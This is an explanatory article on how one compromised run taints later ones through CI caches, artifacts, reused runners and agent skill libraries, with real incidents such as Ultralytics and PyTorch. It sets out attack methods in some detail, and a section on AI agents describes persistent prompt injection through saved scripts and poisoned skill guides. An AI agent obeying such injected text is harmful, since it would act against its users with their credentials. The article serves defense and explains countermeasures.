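# Poisoned build caches and poisoned agent skill libraries: how one compromised run taints later ones

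## How one run can affect the next

Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds, tests and often releases software whenever something happens in its code repository. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools and code. Like CI systems, they increasingly do one task after another, and some keep files from earlier tasks. A run is one execution of a CI job or an agent's task, from start to finish.

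In both CI systems and AI agents, an attack on one run can affect later runs through what the first run saves. An outsider who can influence one run may get it to store a fake file or a misleading note, and a later run with more permissions may then use it. In CI, this material is usually stored on reused machines, in saved build outputs or in shared caches. In agents, it can also be stored in the scripts, instructions and notes that they save for themselves, which are newer targets. Software engineers have worked on the CI problem for years, but it is unclear how much of their experience applies to agents.

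### What a CI system does

A small open-source library might have three maintainers. Its code is kept in a repository, which holds the project's files and the history of every change to them. On GitHub, a widely used code hosting service, the maintainers are collaborators, which means they have permission to write to the repository. A repository can have several parallel versions, called branches. Finished work normally goes into the default branch, which is usually named "main".

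Strangers can contribute too. They first make their changes in a fork, a personal copy of the repository, which leaves the original unaffected. They then open a pull request to propose those changes to the original project, and a collaborator accepts or rejects it.

A CI system saves the maintainers from having to download and test every proposal by hand. GitHub's *Continuous integration* describes how the service builds and tests each change and shows the results in the pull request, where a reviewer can see whether the change introduces an error. The automation starts with a trigger, which may be a new pull request, a push (an upload of new code by a collaborator), a comment or a scheduled time. The trigger starts one or more jobs, each a series of steps that run in order on one machine, called the runner. GitHub supplies runners as freshly created virtual machines, but a project can also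 supply its own, which are called self-hosted runners. An ephemeral environment is a machine or container that exists for only one run.

A typical test job copies the proposed code onto the runner, downloads the project's dependencies (other people's libraries that it needs), then builds and tests the software. The same CI service can also run release jobs, which package the software for users and upload it to a public registry. Uploading requires a credential. CI services store credentials and other sensitive values as secrets. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a job can read a secret only if the project's workflow, the file that defines its jobs, explicitly includes it.

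### Why one project runs code of different trust

To test a stranger's pull request, a job has to run the stranger's code, including any changes to the tests or build scripts. Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, a guide for open-source contributors, describes the danger for any public project as offering "remote code execution as a service".

When an ordinary pull request from a fork triggers a job, GitHub gives the job no secrets and a read-only token (a temporary credential for acting on the repository, which expires when the job ends). Apache rates this arrangement as low-risk. Code in a hostile pull request can still misuse the runner during the job, for instance to attack another service, but it cannot publish anything in the project's name.

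The release job, by contrast, starts when a collaborator pushes to the default branch, runs code that the collaborators have accepted, and holds the publishing credential. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, an attacker who can run commands on the machine running a job could copy the secrets, send them to an outside server and, if the token allows it, change the repository's contents, including its releases. The token's short life offers little protection because the attacker can automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second.

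A low-trust run is one that an outsider's code or text can influence, and a trusted run is one that holds secrets or can publish, deploy or act for a user. Text counts because some triggers, such as a new comment, let anyone feed words into a job, and a carelessly written job can execute them.

A single run can execute a stranger's code while holding the project's credentials. GitHub has a special trigger for pull requests that gives the job access to secrets, and usually write permission, even when the pull request comes from a fork. Apache rates the trigger's risk as critical if a project misconfigures it. An attacker who finds such a run can steal the credential during that run. The risk is harder to see when a project runs strangers' code on one machine and uses its credential only on another. This design is sound as long as nothing passes from one machine to the other.

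### Four conditions for carrying an attack

A cross-run channel is any store through which one run can affect what a later run executes or believes. It may be a folder, a cache, a database or a file of notes. Most of these are harmless most of the time. One of them can carry an attack when four things are true together:

1. A low-trust run can write to the store.
2. The entry outlives the run that wrote it.
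3. A trusted run reads the entry.
4. The trusted run acts on the entry without an adequate check.

Removing any one of the four stops the attack, so a defender can choose among four remedies. These differ considerably in how much effort they take and who has to apply them.

An adequate check has to establish that a file's contents are what a trustworthy source would have produced, because a file can have the right name, the right version number and no sign of damage and still be the wrong file. The check has to compare the contents with something that the low-trust run could not also have changed. A fingerprint stored in the same folder as the file is no use, because the attacker can replace both.

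The specification from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a set of security guidelines developed by industry consensus) applies much the same reasoning in its rules for build system operators. At Build Level 3, a platform must create an ephemeral environment for every build. It must also prevent cache poisoning, in which one build places a false entry in a cache and another build uses it. The specification's test for this is that the output must be identical whether or not the build uses the cache. Requiring fresh machines would not be enough on its own, because a fresh machine can load files from an old store within seconds of starting. Both rules apply even between two builds of the same project, such as a test job and a release job.

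Blocking attacks through one channel does not make a project safe. An attacker who cannot get in through the store may still trick a maintainer into revealing a password. In a 2026 review of the previous year's supply-chain attacks, GitHub observed that they chain several weaknesses together and that no single security measure can stop them all, so it has tried to break the most damaging links.

### The two jobs and a shared folder

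Suppose the three maintainers are tired of waiting for every job to download the same few hundred dependencies. They keep the runners ephemeral but connect them all to one shared folder. Each job now uses the folder's copy of a library if there is one. Otherwise, it downloads the library and saves a copy there for the next job.

A stranger opens a pull request. The test job runs the stranger's code on a new machine with no secrets and a read-only token. The job can write to the shared folder, so the code replaces one of the libraries there with an altered copy that does everything the original did, plus something extra. This works whether or not the tests pass, and the maintainers may well reject the pull request the same afternoon. The altered library stays in the shared folder after the job ends and its machine disappears.

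Three days later a maintainer publishes a new version. The release job starts on another new machine, takes the reviewed code from the default branch and looks for its dependencies in the folder. It finds a library with the expected name and version, so it doesn't download a new copy, and nothing in the job compares the file with the original. When the build uses the library, the stranger's added code runs with all the release job's permissions. It can copy the publishing credential or insert itself into the package that users will install.

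Nobody merged the stranger's code. A reviewer who read every line on the default branch would find nothing wrong, and the test job never had access to the secret. In May 2026, attackers used a similar method to publish 84 malicious package files from TanStack, a JavaScript project (SLSA, 2026). In that attack, GitHub's shared cache served the same purpose as the folder.

Each condition suggests a fix. The maintainers could let jobs for pull requests read the folder but not write to it. Those jobs would then have to download whatever was missing every time, which is a small drawback. GitHub made a comparable change to its own cache in June 2026 (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). The maintainers could also empty the folder after every run, but then it would no longer be useful. Or they could keep the release job from using the folder at all. Releases would be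 slower, which matters little for a project that publishes twice a month, but whoever adds another job with a secret would have to remember to apply the same rule.

The remaining repair is to have the release job refuse any file that does not match a list of fingerprints held in the repository. A fingerprint is a short value computed from a library's contents. This check works well for a published library, because it has one correct version whose fingerprint can be known in advance. It is much harder for an intermediate build output from an earlier run, because the maintainers often have no independent record of what the file should contain. The surest way to get one is to compute the file again, which is the work the cache was meant to avoid.

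### The same attack on an agent

A user asks an AI agent to collect data from a website that a stranger controls, and text on the site leads the agent to put a harmful step into a helper script it writes for the task. The agent saves the script in a folder that persists after the task ends. A week later, while working on a new task with access to the user's email account, the agent finds the script, judges it suitable and runs it without checking its contents.

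The text on the website is a prompt injection, meaning text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Security researchers have begun to describe the delayed form of this attack in terms close to the four conditions. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the attacker's influence survives the end of one session, enters the agent's working context in a later one and affects what the agent says or does there. The attacker in this model has no special access and never touches the agent's memory directly. The agent saves the harmful text itself during ordinary work, and may summarise or reword it. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask for later, or still be active when the attack takes effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state, makes the related point that a later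 tool call can give stored text a power to direct actions that it didn't have when the agent received it.

The write condition is therefore broader than it looks in the folder example. Blocking the stranger from the store is not enough if the agent will write to it on the stranger's behalf.

The entry need not be code, either. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes a case with two skills, which are reusable units of code, instructions or both that an agent can load for a task. An attacker has altered the reference guide of a skill for summarising documents. While summarising customer support records, the agent follows the guide and notes in the summary file that an additional upload is still pending. In a later session, the user asks the agent only to send the summary to the support portal. The agent no longer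 has the earlier conversation, but the file remains, and the agent can mistake the extra upload for part of the task. A list of fingerprints would help little here, because nobody knows the exact text of a correct summary in advance.

### Why anyone keeps files between runs

All of this would be easy to prevent if every run started with no files and left none behind, but people keep files between runs to save time. A build cache keeps files so that later runs don't have to download or compute them again. GitHub's *Dependency caching* recommends using one for files that change little and take a lot of work to regenerate. An artifact, by contrast, is something a run saves on purpose for people or later runs to use, such as a finished program or a log. *Dependency caching* also tells developers to treat anything that comes out of a cache as untrusted input.

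Caching is more common in busy projects, but it often doesn't make builds faster. *How Developers Adopt, Use, and Evolve CI/CD Caching* (Hasan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 repositories that use GitHub's CI service and found that 266 had enabled caching at some point. Those 266 were more active and popular than the rest. *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (Ghaleb, da Costa and Zou, 2026) measured the effect on build speed in 513,384 builds from 1,279 projects on Travis CI, an older service. About a third of the projects that adopted caching cut their build times substantially, and the rest saw no reduction. Neglect may explain some of these failures, since 80% of the projects without a gain did not maintain their caches regularly. The builds also date from 2016 or earlier, and the tools have changed since. Still, a fair number of projects probably take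 on the risk of a shared cache and get little speed in return.

Ghaleb and colleagues also found out-of-date files in the caches of 27% of projects, and corrupted or outdated caches were among the problems developers reported most. Runs therefore pick up wrong files from earlier runs quite often, even without an attacker. The Travis CI team usually advised developers to clear the cache, which solved most of the problems.

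Clearing everything is a less attractive remedy for an agent. Anthropic's engineering article *Code execution with MCP* recommends that agents save working code from one task as a function for later ones, building up a toolbox over time. Some of these functions just save time, as a cached library does. But a script may also record something the agent learned by trial and error, such as which of three ways of querying a badly documented database returns the right records. A CI job should always be able to rebuild its cache in a few more minutes, whereas an agent that loses such a script has to solve the problem again and may not succeed.

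## 2022 and 2023: poisoned artifacts and reused build machines

In 2022 and 2023, security researchers found two real setups on GitHub with the same weakness as the simplified shared folder example. In one, a workflow fetched artifacts that a different workflow had saved. In the other, a project ran multiple jobs on the same machine without wiping it between them.

### A stranger's file under the project's name

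GitHub stores each run's artifacts separately, and only jobs in that run can add to them. In 2022 GitHub's standard download tool could fetch artifacts only from the same run. This was safe but inconvenient, because a release workflow might need a website's front end from one workflow and its server program from another.

Developers got around the limit with GitHub's API, which let a workflow search for artifacts from other workflows. Workflows typically requested the newest file with a certain name. On 8 December 2022, Legit Security, a software supply chain security company, announced that attackers could exploit this workaround because the API's results did not show whether a file came from the project's own code or from a stranger's fork.

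An attacker would fork the project, edit the build workflow in the fork so that it uploaded an altered artifact under the usual name, and open a pull request. The resulting run would have no secrets, as intended, but it would still upload the artifact. When the project's release workflow next downloaded the newest artifact of that name, it would get the attacker's copy and use it with the project's permissions. Legit Security called the technique artifact poisoning.

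The company's main example was a workflow in one of the Rust programming language project's repositories. The workflow downloaded a ready-made library from a separate repository and loaded it during the build. If an attacker had opened a pull request against that separate repository, the workflow would have downloaded the altered library without any change to the Rust project itself. Rust had not restricted the workflow's token, so the attacker's code could have changed branches and releases. It could also have read secrets such as cloud credentials.

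Legit Security reported the flaw to the Rust security team on 15 September 2022. The team switched off GitHub's CI service for that repository the same day and fixed the workflow 11 days later.

GitHub had known about the problem since April. In June it added information to the API's responses so that developers could tell trusted artifacts from untrusted ones, and it paid Legit Security a bounty. But it did not consider passing artifacts between workflows a significant risk in itself, and it left developers to check the artifacts in their own workflows. More than 12,000 repositories depended on one popular add-on for fetching artifacts across workflows, though presumably not all of them used it in a trusted run. Legit Security found that the vast majority of such add-ons were vulnerable.

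Most of the fixes that Legit Security recommended restrict where a file can come from. A workflow can name the exact run or commit whose artifact it wants, or it can reject anything that came from a pull request. Checking a file's contents works when they are very simple. For example, a workflow that expects a pull request's number can reject anything that isn't a number, but no comparably easy test exists for a compiled library.

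The attacker's file does not have to stay in place for long. GitHub keeps artifacts for up to 90 days, according to Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. A request for the newest file would return the poisoned copy only until the project's next build produced a newer one, but that could take weeks on a project that rarely runs builds.

### What survives on a reused machine

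Artifact poisoning works even if every job gets a new machine. When a project reuses its machines, an attacker can also leave things on the machine itself.

Projects may supply their own runners because they need unusual hardware, particular software or access to an internal network. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023), Adnan Khan explained that a machine set up by following the steps on GitHub's "add a runner" page registers with GitHub, runs a job and waits for the next one. Nothing in those steps wipes the disk or restarts the system between jobs. The default runner is therefore not ephemeral, and Khan thought many users would never read the documentation that warns them.

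The runner software normally stops leftover processes when a job ends, but a hostile job can exempt its own and leave a program running in the background. The security company Praetorian first documented this trick in 2022, according to *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors* (Pellitteri and Lo Prete, 2026). A hostile job can also replace a tool that later jobs will call, such as a compiler, or look for credentials that the owners have left on the machine, such as access keys for other servers.

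The background program is probably the most useful to an attacker, because it can wait for a job that has secrets. A pull request from a fork brings none, but a trusted job may run on the same machine a few hours later. While that job runs, its token and some of its secrets are in files on the disk, where the attacker's program can read them.

A project could be exposed even if it tested strangers' code only on GitHub's machines and kept its own for releases. By default, any workflow in a repository, including one triggered by a fork, could use the repository's self-hosted runners. GitHub also applied the pull request's changes to the workflow file before running it, so a stranger could edit the line that selected the machine.

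### One corrected typo

The main obstacle was a rule GitHub introduced in April 2021, which required a collaborator to approve workflow runs for first-time contributors. In July, GitHub added settings for maintainers who wanted a different rule. It seems to have been guarding against a fairly mild danger. In its documentation from that period, GitHub noted that workflows from forks had no access to sensitive data and described abusive ones as a possible "annoyance for maintainers".

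That reasoning fits GitHub's own disposable machines reasonably well, but it fails on a reused machine because the sensitive data arrives later. The default rule also stopped applying once a project had merged anything from the person, so someone who had corrected a single typo could have later pull requests run without approval. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) suggested that GitHub could make it more obvious to maintainers when an approval gives a contributor such rights.

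### GitHub's runner images

Khan tried this on GitHub itself. GitHub's hosted runners start from standard disk images, which contain the operating system and common tools. GitHub maintains the code for these images in a public repository, and from February to July 2023 it built some of them on self-hosted runners that were not ephemeral. The repository also used the default approval setting.

On 18 July 2023 Khan proposed a one-character typo fix, which GitHub merged two days later. On 21 July he opened a second pull request whose workflow ran on the self-hosted machines. The workflow installed another copy of GitHub's runner program there and connected it to one of his private repositories. Khan chose this program because he knew the machines could already communicate with GitHub. He timed the pull request to come shortly before a scheduled nightly build.

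When the build started, he copied its token, which had write access to the repository, and used it to delete the logs of his own runs. He also obtained administrator credentials for the internal system that managed GitHub's macOS machines. He did not log in to that system because he already had enough evidence for a report.

On one Linux machine he had accidentally put his program inside the folder that held the project's code, and the nightly build's routine cleaning of that folder removed it. The programs he had put elsewhere survived. Cleaning the project's folder between jobs is therefore much weaker than replacing the machine, even though both look like a fresh start from inside the build.

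Khan reported the problem on 22 July. GitHub began its repairs three days later, and on 14 November it closed the case and paid him $20,000. He published his account in December. He was confident that he could have merged code into the main branch, and he thought that with weekly releases nobody would have noticed in time. But he could not say whether the altered code would have reached the finished images, because only GitHub knew what other checks it had in place.

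If the attack had worked, it would have affected nearly everyone who used GitHub's hosted runners. Each runner is a copy of an image made by a build job, so an attacker who altered that image would have compromised every new machine from the moment it started.

### PyTorch

After the GitHub case, Khan and a colleague, John Stawinski, looked for the same weakness elsewhere. They found thousands of exposed repositories, according to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain Compromise*. One of their first targets was PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework that began at Meta and now belongs to the Linux Foundation.

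PyTorch reused self-hosted runners between jobs and did not require approval for previous contributors. Stawinski and Khan became contributors by correcting a typo in a documentation file, then used a second pull request to install their own runner program on PyTorch's machines. They waited for a trusted job and took its token.

At first, the researchers could not reach some of the most valuable credentials, the access tokens for automated PyTorch accounts. The workflow that used these tokens ran on GitHub's hosted machines, where the researchers had no program running. But the token they had already stolen let them create a branch, alter a script that the workflow called, and start the workflow on that branch. The hosted machine ran the altered script even though the machine was brand new.

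The tokens they obtained gave access to more than 93 repositories, with administrator rights over several. They also obtained keys for PyTorch's storage on Amazon's cloud. SecurityWeek quotes Stawinski as saying they could have uploaded malicious PyTorch releases to GitHub and Amazon, and potentially added code to the main branch. As proof, they put Stawinski's name in the title of an existing release.

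They reported the flaw to Meta in August 2023. Two months later Meta said it considered the problem mitigated, which they disputed. In December it paid them $5,000 plus a small supplement for the delay. Stawinski published the details on 11 January 2024, according to Wiz. The bounty looks low beside GitHub's $20,000, given what the two could have released. Their wider campaign produced dozens of reports and earned more than $250,000 in bounties, according to a talk abstract published by Praetorian.

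The problem persisted despite the publicity. In July 2024, Hugo Vincent described in *GitHub Actions exploitation* how outsiders could get into internal networks through self-hosted runners. His examples were the programming language Haskell and a project called Scroll.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers who reported what they found. They show that the route worked on real projects with real credentials and that GitHub did not notice Khan's programs on its machines, but they can't show how often criminals had used the route.

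### One fresh machine per job, and approval for every outsider

This work led to two recommendations. A project should run each job on an isolated, ephemeral runner, and a collaborator should approve every workflow run from an outside contributor, even one whose typo fixes the project has already accepted. Changing the approval setting takes one menu selection, and Khan considered it the easiest fix.

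The fresh machine removes the second of the four conditions, at least for anything stored on the machine. The job's background programs and altered tools disappear when it ends, so they cannot affect later jobs. The approval rule weakens the first condition by making it harder for a stranger to run anything.

Approval takes maintainers' time. They have to read each outsider's proposal before the tests run, when they know least about whether it is worth reading, and the contributor has to wait. PyTorch, which had thousands of contributors, decided against the rule and relied on other controls. Approval also depends on the reviewer's attention. Khan noted that an attacker could still hide the harmful part in a large, otherwise legitimate change, although he expected this to succeed much less often.

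The main drawback of fresh machines is the upkeep. GitHub's *Self-hosted runners reference* describes an ephemeral mode in which GitHub assigns a runner one job and then removes it from its list. The owner has to write the automation that wipes the machine, and should also send the logs elsewhere so they aren't lost with the runner. GitHub's recommended system for creating and removing runners automatically is for organisations that already have expertise in Kubernetes, a complex tool for managing containers. This is a lot of work for a small volunteer project.

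Builds also take longer on a new machine, because it lacks the compilers and libraries that a reused one has kept from earlier jobs. A shared cache would save some of that time, but it carries the same risk as the maintainers' shared folder.

Fresh machines don't protect against poisoned artifacts either, because GitHub stores artifacts separately. They also don't help if a single run executes a stranger's code while holding the project's secrets, or if the image they start from is already compromised. A new machine on a company's internal network can still reach everything else on it. Khan said he and Stawinski had also exploited ephemeral self-hosted runners during their campaign, but he did not explain how in that account.

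Some operators combine single-use machines with code review requirements so that a project can't adopt one without the other. Charmhub's *How to comply with security requirements* describes a runner manager that gives each runner its own single-use virtual machine and refuses to run jobs for a repository whose settings don't meet its rules. Those rules are meant to ensure that someone trusted has reviewed all the code.

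### Rogue runners in the Shai-Hulud worm

In 2025 criminals used the runner program in a different way. Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), moved through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. It stole credentials from machines where people installed infected packages and used them to infect more packages. The first wave came in September. A second began on 24 November and infected over 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). The security company Sysdig counted nearly 1,000 packages and reported leaked credentials for more than 25,000 repositories.

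The second version of the worm also left the attackers a way back in. Pellitteri and Lo Prete report that when it found a GitHub credential with enough permissions, it created a new public repository under the victim's account and registered the infected machine as a self-hosted runner for it. It then added a deliberately flawed workflow that could execute anything written in the repository's discussion forum as a command on the victim's machine, so the attackers could control the machine by posting a message. The runner was GitHub's genuine program and communicated only with GitHub, so its traffic looked like ordinary development work to most network defences.

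Khan and Stawinski had installed extra runners on machines that already served as runners. Shai-Hulud turned developers' own computers into runners. The advice about fresh machines is hard to apply to these computers because they are supposed to keep their files from one day to the next. The backdoor stopped when the computer restarted, but Pellitteri and Lo Prete point out that GitHub's own tools could have made it start again automatically. They advise organisations to check their list of registered runners for any they didn't create, and to search GitHub's audit log for past registrations.

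### GitHub's guidance in 2026

GitHub now advises in its *Secure use reference* that public repositories should "almost never" use self-hosted runners. Private repositories need care too, because anyone who can read one can usually fork it and open a pull request. If a whole organisation shares a runner, GitHub may send it jobs from several repositories, so a compromise in one can spread to the others. GitHub suggests dividing runners into groups to limit the damage.

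Some customers apply the 2023 remedy themselves by destroying each self-hosted runner after a job. GitHub warns that this may be less effective than they hope, because an ordinary runner may receive a second job before it is destroyed. GitHub offers "just-in-time" runners, which perform at most one job before GitHub removes them from its list of runners. The owner still has to make sure that the environment is clean, because a new runner on reused hardware that nobody wiped may expose information from earlier jobs.

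In June 2026 GitHub also released a preview of rules that let administrators specify which people and events may trigger workflows, regardless of what a commit's workflow file contains. Since July it has automatically held any run in a public repository that it identifies as a potentially malicious run until a collaborator approves it. This goes beyond the 2021 rule because it also responds to attackers who push harmful workflows with stolen credentials and so don't look like outsiders. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) pointed out that GitHub has not disclosed what makes a run suspicious or how many false alarms it expects.

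In its March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub argued that runners should not be treated as "disposable black boxes" and set out plans to monitor their processes and files during jobs. It is building a firewall for its hosted runners that operates outside the virtual machine, so an attacker who takes full control of the machine still can't switch off the firewall. By the summer, GitHub had a technical preview that recorded outgoing connections but did not yet block them.

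## 2024: the shared cache carries taint between fresh machines

GitHub destroys each of its hosted runners after a single job, which already satisfied the advice from the 2023 research. But many jobs also used GitHub's cache, which stores files on separate servers, so a file from one job could still reach the next job's machine.

Adnan Khan's *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (May 2024) showed that a stranger's code running under GitHub's special pull request trigger could write to the cache, even when the job had a read-only token and no secrets, and that jobs with far more power would read what it wrote. Khan, who had broken into GitHub's reused runners the year before, found the problem while building a tool to find vulnerable workflows in bulk. The tool kept flagging workflows that developers had restricted in this way. They looked like false alarms because the stranger's code seemed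 to have nothing to steal and nowhere to write. Khan later recalled in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* that he, like most developers, had thought this setup was secure.

### GitHub's cache in May 2024

A cache entry is a compressed archive of files with two labels, a key and a version. Developers choose the key, usually by putting a formula in the workflow file. The version is a hash of the list of folders to save and a few other predictable details. A job restores its libraries by sending both labels to GitHub, which returns the matching entry.

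The runner computes both labels itself. Khan studied the exchange between a runner and GitHub, reproduced it with his own program, and found that the server treated the labels as plain text. The server did not check that a job had followed the workflow's formula or that an archive came from the listed folders, so a hostile job could put any label on any archive.

The key doesn't have to match exactly, either, because a workflow can list fallback keys, which GitHub treats as prefixes. If a job finds nothing under `npm-feature-d5ea0750`, it can accept the newest entry whose key starts with `npm-feature-`, according to GitHub's *cache action usage*. This is sensible for an honest build, since last week's libraries are mostly still right and the job only has to download the difference, but it also means an attacker doesn't need to know the exact key. In 2024, prefix matching applied only to workflows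 that had set fallback keys, but since a 2025 update GitHub has treated every key as a possible prefix.

Nobody can change the contents of an existing entry, and deleting one takes a token with write permission, which the locked-down jobs didn't have. But GitHub automatically deletes any entry that no job has used for seven days, and when a repository's cache grows beyond 10 GB, it deletes the least recently used entries to make room. In 2024 this second clean-up ran roughly once a day. An attacker could upload junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then save poisoned ones under the same keys.

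GitHub's server enforced only the boundary between branches. A job can read cache entries from its own branch and the default branch, but not from a sibling branch, so a job on the default branch can read only that branch's entries. Entries saved by an ordinary pull request are available only to re-runs of that pull request. This gives much better protection than the three maintainers' shared folder, which any job could alter for every other job. The special trigger undoes the protection because GitHub runs its jobs in the context of the default branch. Anything they saved there was available to every workflow in the repository that used the cache.

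Accounts differ on how firm the branch boundary was. Woodruff (2025), in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, said that the runner itself added the branch name to the key, so one branch could overwrite another's entries. Khan and GitHub both describe a check on the server, which seems more likely. Khan's attacks all started from code running in the default branch's context, and he wouldn't have needed that if any pull request could write to any branch's cache.

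A job needs a credential to save a cache entry. GitHub gave one to every job, including jobs whose workflows never used caching. Developers had made a separate token read-only through the permissions block in the workflow file, but that block had no effect on the cache credential. In May 2024 the cache credential also stayed valid for six hours, even if the job finished in two minutes.

The last weakness was in how a job restored an entry. GitHub's tool had the list of folders that the workflow had requested, but it unpacked the whole archive without checking the contents against that list. An entry that should have held only downloaded libraries could also replace the project's build settings or other files that the job was about to use. Khan thought GitHub should unpack only the requested folders, but he acknowledged that this change might break builds for developers who relied on the old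 behaviour.

### A key made from a lockfile

Suppose the three maintainers have replaced their shared folder with GitHub's cache. Their repository contains a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every dependency. Each job computes a fingerprint of the lockfile and puts it in the cache key. If the fingerprint is `d5ea0750`, the key is `npm-d5ea0750`. When a maintainer updates a library, the lockfile and its fingerprint change. The next job finds no entry under the new key, downloads all the dependencies again and saves a new archive.

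This works well for its purpose, which is to stop a job from using last month's libraries by mistake. It doesn't detect tampering with the archive, because the job takes the fingerprint of the lockfile it already has and never of the archive it receives. It can still look like a security check, since people use the same kind of fingerprint to detect tampering.

The maintainers also have a small workflow that comments on each pull request. It uses the special trigger and runs part of the proposed code, with a read-only token and no secrets. A stranger's code runs there, computes the key from the public lockfile, and saves an archive with one altered library under `npm-d5ea0750`. When the release job starts on a new machine, it computes the same key from the reviewed lockfile, finds an exact match and unpacks the stranger's archive. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes the key of such an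 entry as falsified, because the contents did not come from the source the key refers to.

If a genuine entry already exists under that key, the attacker has to force it out or wait for GitHub to remove it. It can be easier to fill the next key before the project needs it. Many projects use a bot that opens a pull request whenever a dependency has a new version. That pull request contains the future lockfile, so anyone can work out which key the default branch will need after the merge and fill it in advance. Updating dependencies promptly is otherwise good practice, but it gives an attacker more of these opportunities.

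Some lockfiles also contain a fingerprint for each library, and a package manager that rechecked these fingerprints after restoring the cache could catch the altered library. The check would not help if the archive had replaced a different file, such as a build script.

### Angular and other projects

Khan's main test was on Angular, Google's web application framework. Since October 2023, the project had tested outsiders' pull requests on Sauce Labs, a commercial service. The workflow ran the outsiders' code under the special trigger without approval, but with a read-only token. An attacker could steal only the Sauce Labs credential, and Khan thought Google had probably accepted that small risk.

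He reported on 5 March 2024 that the workflow could be a way into the cache. Google couldn't reproduce the attack in a fork and gave him permission to try it on the real repository. On 9 March he filled the cache with junk and repeatedly tried to save his own entries. He had to be quick because Angular's developers often opened or updated pull requests, and each one could recreate a genuine entry within minutes.

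Khan succeeded, but he also broke all of Angular's automated builds. His archive replaced a settings file with a copy he had prepared a few days earlier, and the project had changed the file since then. With a current copy, the builds would probably have worked as normal while running his added command, and nothing in the repository would have shown the change. Khan told Google which cache entries to delete.

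The attack could have exposed the credentials for publishing Angular's documentation websites. Google paid $1,000 on 19 March because it did not consider this a threat to the framework itself. Khan found the same weakness in several other projects:

| Project | What an attacker could have reached | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Angular | Credentials for publishing its documentation websites | $1,000 |
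| MDN, Mozilla's documentation for web developers | The contents of the website | $3,000 |
| Besu, software for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network | A credential for publishing Besu's container images, which could then steal users' private keys | $2,000 |
| Temporian, a Google software library | A token with write access to the repository | None listed |
| A Chainguard plug-in for the code-signing tool Cosign | Access to the key that signs releases | None listed |

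Chainguard sells software supply-chain security, so its developers presumably knew the risks better than most. They ran strangers' code in a locked-down job and signed releases in a separate workflow. But the release workflow used the shared cache before signing, so strangers' code could still affect a release through the cache.

### "Working as intended"

Khan also reported the six-hour credential to GitHub, mainly to get it on the record. GitHub confirmed his findings but decided they were not a significant security risk and paid no bounty. It argued that an attacker first has to obtain the credential and can then already misuse it while the job is running, so the six-hour lifetime only gives them more time. GitHub said it might shorten that lifetime at some point. It also did not consider the weak checks on cache archives a security issue.

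Khan accepted that, strictly speaking, the attack crossed no security boundary, but he argued that the danger of a flaw also depends on how often an attack succeeds and how likely someone is to notice it. Without the long window, an attacker would have to break in several times or keep one job running for hours, and a maintainer might well notice that.

GitHub's argument about the six hours is reasonable, but it doesn't address the more basic problem. Developers had used GitHub's permissions block to restrict these jobs so that a stranger's code couldn't change anything important, and GitHub then issued a second credential that the block didn't cover. As with artifacts in 2022, GitHub left developers to deal with a risk that many of them had no reason to suspect.

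In late 2024, GitHub changed the credential so that it could no longer write to the cache after its job had ended, which meant an attacker had to do all the poisoning during the job. GitHub also added clearer warnings to its documentation about running untrusted code in the default branch's context. But a stranger's code could still write to the default branch's cache, and GitHub did not prevent this until June 2026.

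### Ultralytics

On 4 December 2024, criminals used cache poisoning against Ultralytics, a Python package for recognising objects in images. Users had downloaded it about 68 million times from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.

The attacker got in through a flaw that Khan had reported to the project in August. One of the project's workflows inserted the name of a pull request's branch into a command, so a stranger could run code on the machine by putting it in the branch name. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the maintainers fixed the flaw the day he reported it but accidentally reintroduced it ten days later. In December the attacker opened two pull requests from branches whose names contained code. The workflow used the special trigger, so the attacker obtained the cache credential and several of the project's secrets.

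The attacker then poisoned the cache of Python libraries that the release workflow used. Version 8.3.41 appeared on PyPI that evening with a hidden program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The release stayed up for about 12 hours. Google Colab, a service for running Python code online, began suspending users' accounts because its abuse detection had flagged the mining. Other users complained about overloaded processors or saw that the package didn't match the code on GitHub.

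The maintainers removed the version and released 8.3.42 the next day. It also contained the miner, because they had built it with the same poisoned cache. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* pointed out that users who updated might have assumed they were now safe. PyPI removed 8.3.42 after an hour.

The second phase did not involve the cache. On 7 December, the attacker used an old publishing token to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI, where each stayed up for around eight hours. Ultralytics had switched to Trusted Publishing, which lets a named workflow upload to PyPI without a long-lived token. But it had not revoked the old token, which was still among the secrets available to the compromised workflow.

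Ultralytics is an imperfect test of how much damage a poisoned cache can do alone. The attacker appears to have controlled the project's bot account, which started the first malicious release, and Woodruff thinks the same person had removed a check on who could publish. Someone with that much access had other ways to attack. Still, the cache let the attacker put the miner into an official release without adding it to the source code.

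In *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, GitGuardian recovered a deleted file from the attack and found it was a copy of the demonstration code Khan had published seven months earlier. Khan had warned readers not to use it without permission. His publication alerted defenders, but it also saved the attacker a good deal of work.

### What the provenance records showed

The Ultralytics workflow produced provenance, a signed record of which source, workflow and build system made each file. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains how these records narrowed the investigation. The records for 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were valid and named the project's normal release workflow, so nobody had uploaded those files with a stolen token. The malicious code had to come from either the repository or the build. The repository did not contain the miner, so investigators looked at the build and found the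 poisoned cache.

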